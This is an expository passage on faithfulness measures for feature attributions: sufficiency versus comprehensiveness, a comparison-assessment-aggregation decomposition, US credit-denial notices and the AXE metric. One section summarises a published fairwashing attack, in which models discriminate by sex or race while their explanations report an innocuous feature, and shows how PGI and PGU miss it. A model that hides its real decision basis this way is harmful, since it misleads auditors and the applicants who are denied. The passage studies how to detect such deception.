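Sufficiency and deletion rank the last two rows in opposite orders. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so sufficiency is $20 - 7 = 13$. Keeping only features 3 and 4 leaves 6, so sufficiency is 14, which is worse. But deleting features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, to 5, while deleting features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, to 1, which is better. Across all three rows, each measure ranks a different explanation first.

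More data or better code would not remove this conflict, because every number in the table is exact. The proof shows that reversals can happen but does not establish how often. The reversal between sufficiency and comprehensiveness depends on interactions between features. If a model only adds up its features' contributions, a set of features that adds more when kept also takes away more when deleted, so the two measures always agree. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) also treats being sufficient for a prediction and being necessary for it as separate properties.

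### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues split each measure into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment defines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one score. They rewrote eight measures in this form, including these six:

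| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The change matches what the attributions predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops go with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | The score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked features replaced | The score falls | Average |
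| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| PGU | Noise on low-ranked features | The score stays the same | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might agree on exactly what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it. Or they might share a general requirement that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third, because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A highlighted phrase makes no definite claim, since it could mean that the prediction depends on the phrase, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the phrase is enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests.

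If the two removal orders test different claims, the low agreement between them in Tomsett and colleagues' earlier reliability tests is not necessarily a defect. But this does not explain why tiny changes scrambled the faithfulness correlation's rankings. The claim under test had stayed the same, so that was a failure of measurement.

The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is also weaker than it looks, because the three-part form covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test of what happens inside a network. Measures chosen this way will appear to share one standard of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

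### US credit-denial notices

If the general requirement is incomplete, the evaluator has to complete it for each use. Shanklin and colleagues try to do this for the notices that US lenders must send to people they deny credit. The law requires a notice to give the "principal reasons" for the decision, and the official guidance says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

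Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons to give an applicant when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the method ranks possible notices exactly as a weighted version of the faithfulness correlation would, so they could examine its parts separately.

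The notice is meant to tell applicants why they fell short of approval, which favours a reference profile close to the threshold. One method in the official guidance supports this choice by comparing applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's method allows such a profile, but its published example uses a more favourable one, set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

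Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

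Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail too. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open. Their approach requires a notice's designers to state and defend its claims, but it can't guarantee that the law or the applicant's interests will determine a single measure.

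### AXE and the case for rejecting measures

Others conclude that some measures are invalid. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some fidelity measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) reject two whole families of measures in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*.

One family of measures compares attributions with a supposed correct answer. For logistic regression, OpenXAI uses the model's coefficients as the correct attributions for every input. Rawal and colleagues object that an explanation of one prediction should depend on the input. They also point out that measures that compare only ranks and signs give the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

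The other family is perturbation tests such as PGI and PGU, whose scores depend partly on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues argue that these tests are biased towards explainers that work similarly. PGI and PGU also ranked random explanations surprisingly high on OpenXAI's datasets.

Their alternative, AXE, uses only real inputs. For each input, it takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the inputs in the dataset that are most similar to it on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours correctly predict the model's output for the original. The score is the share of inputs for which they do.

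Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$, and the input is $(2, 2)$. Inputs with a similar $x_1$ all get "yes", so an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first scores about 1. In Rawal and colleagues' synthetic data, inputs with a similar $x_2$ get "yes" about half the time, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first scores about 0.5. PGI is zero for both explanations unless the noise is wide enough to make $x_1$ negative, and noise that wide often produces unrealistic inputs.

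The main test of AXE concerned fairwashing, or hiding discrimination behind a harmless-looking explanation. Rawal and colleagues used a published attack that builds models which decide by sex or race but make LIME or SHAP report an innocuous feature. Because they knew which feature each model used, they could check whether a measure scored the true explanation above the false one. AXE did so for all ten models, while PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. For one credit model, PGI scored the false explanation higher (0.148 against 0.032), while AXE scored the true one higher (1.00 against 0.68).

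This is direct evidence against relying on PGI and PGU where someone may have designed the model to deceive. It doesn't show that PGI and PGU are invalid for ordinary models. A conflict between two measures is also not enough to reject either, since the measures may test different claims.

AXE also has a weakness, because a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. Suppose a lender's model decides by race alone, and postcode predicts race correctly for 95% of applicants. An explanation that attributes the decisions to postcode could then score about 0.95, almost as high as the correct explanation. Changing an applicant's postcode and rerunning the model would reveal the error, but the altered applicant might be the kind of artificial input that Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid.
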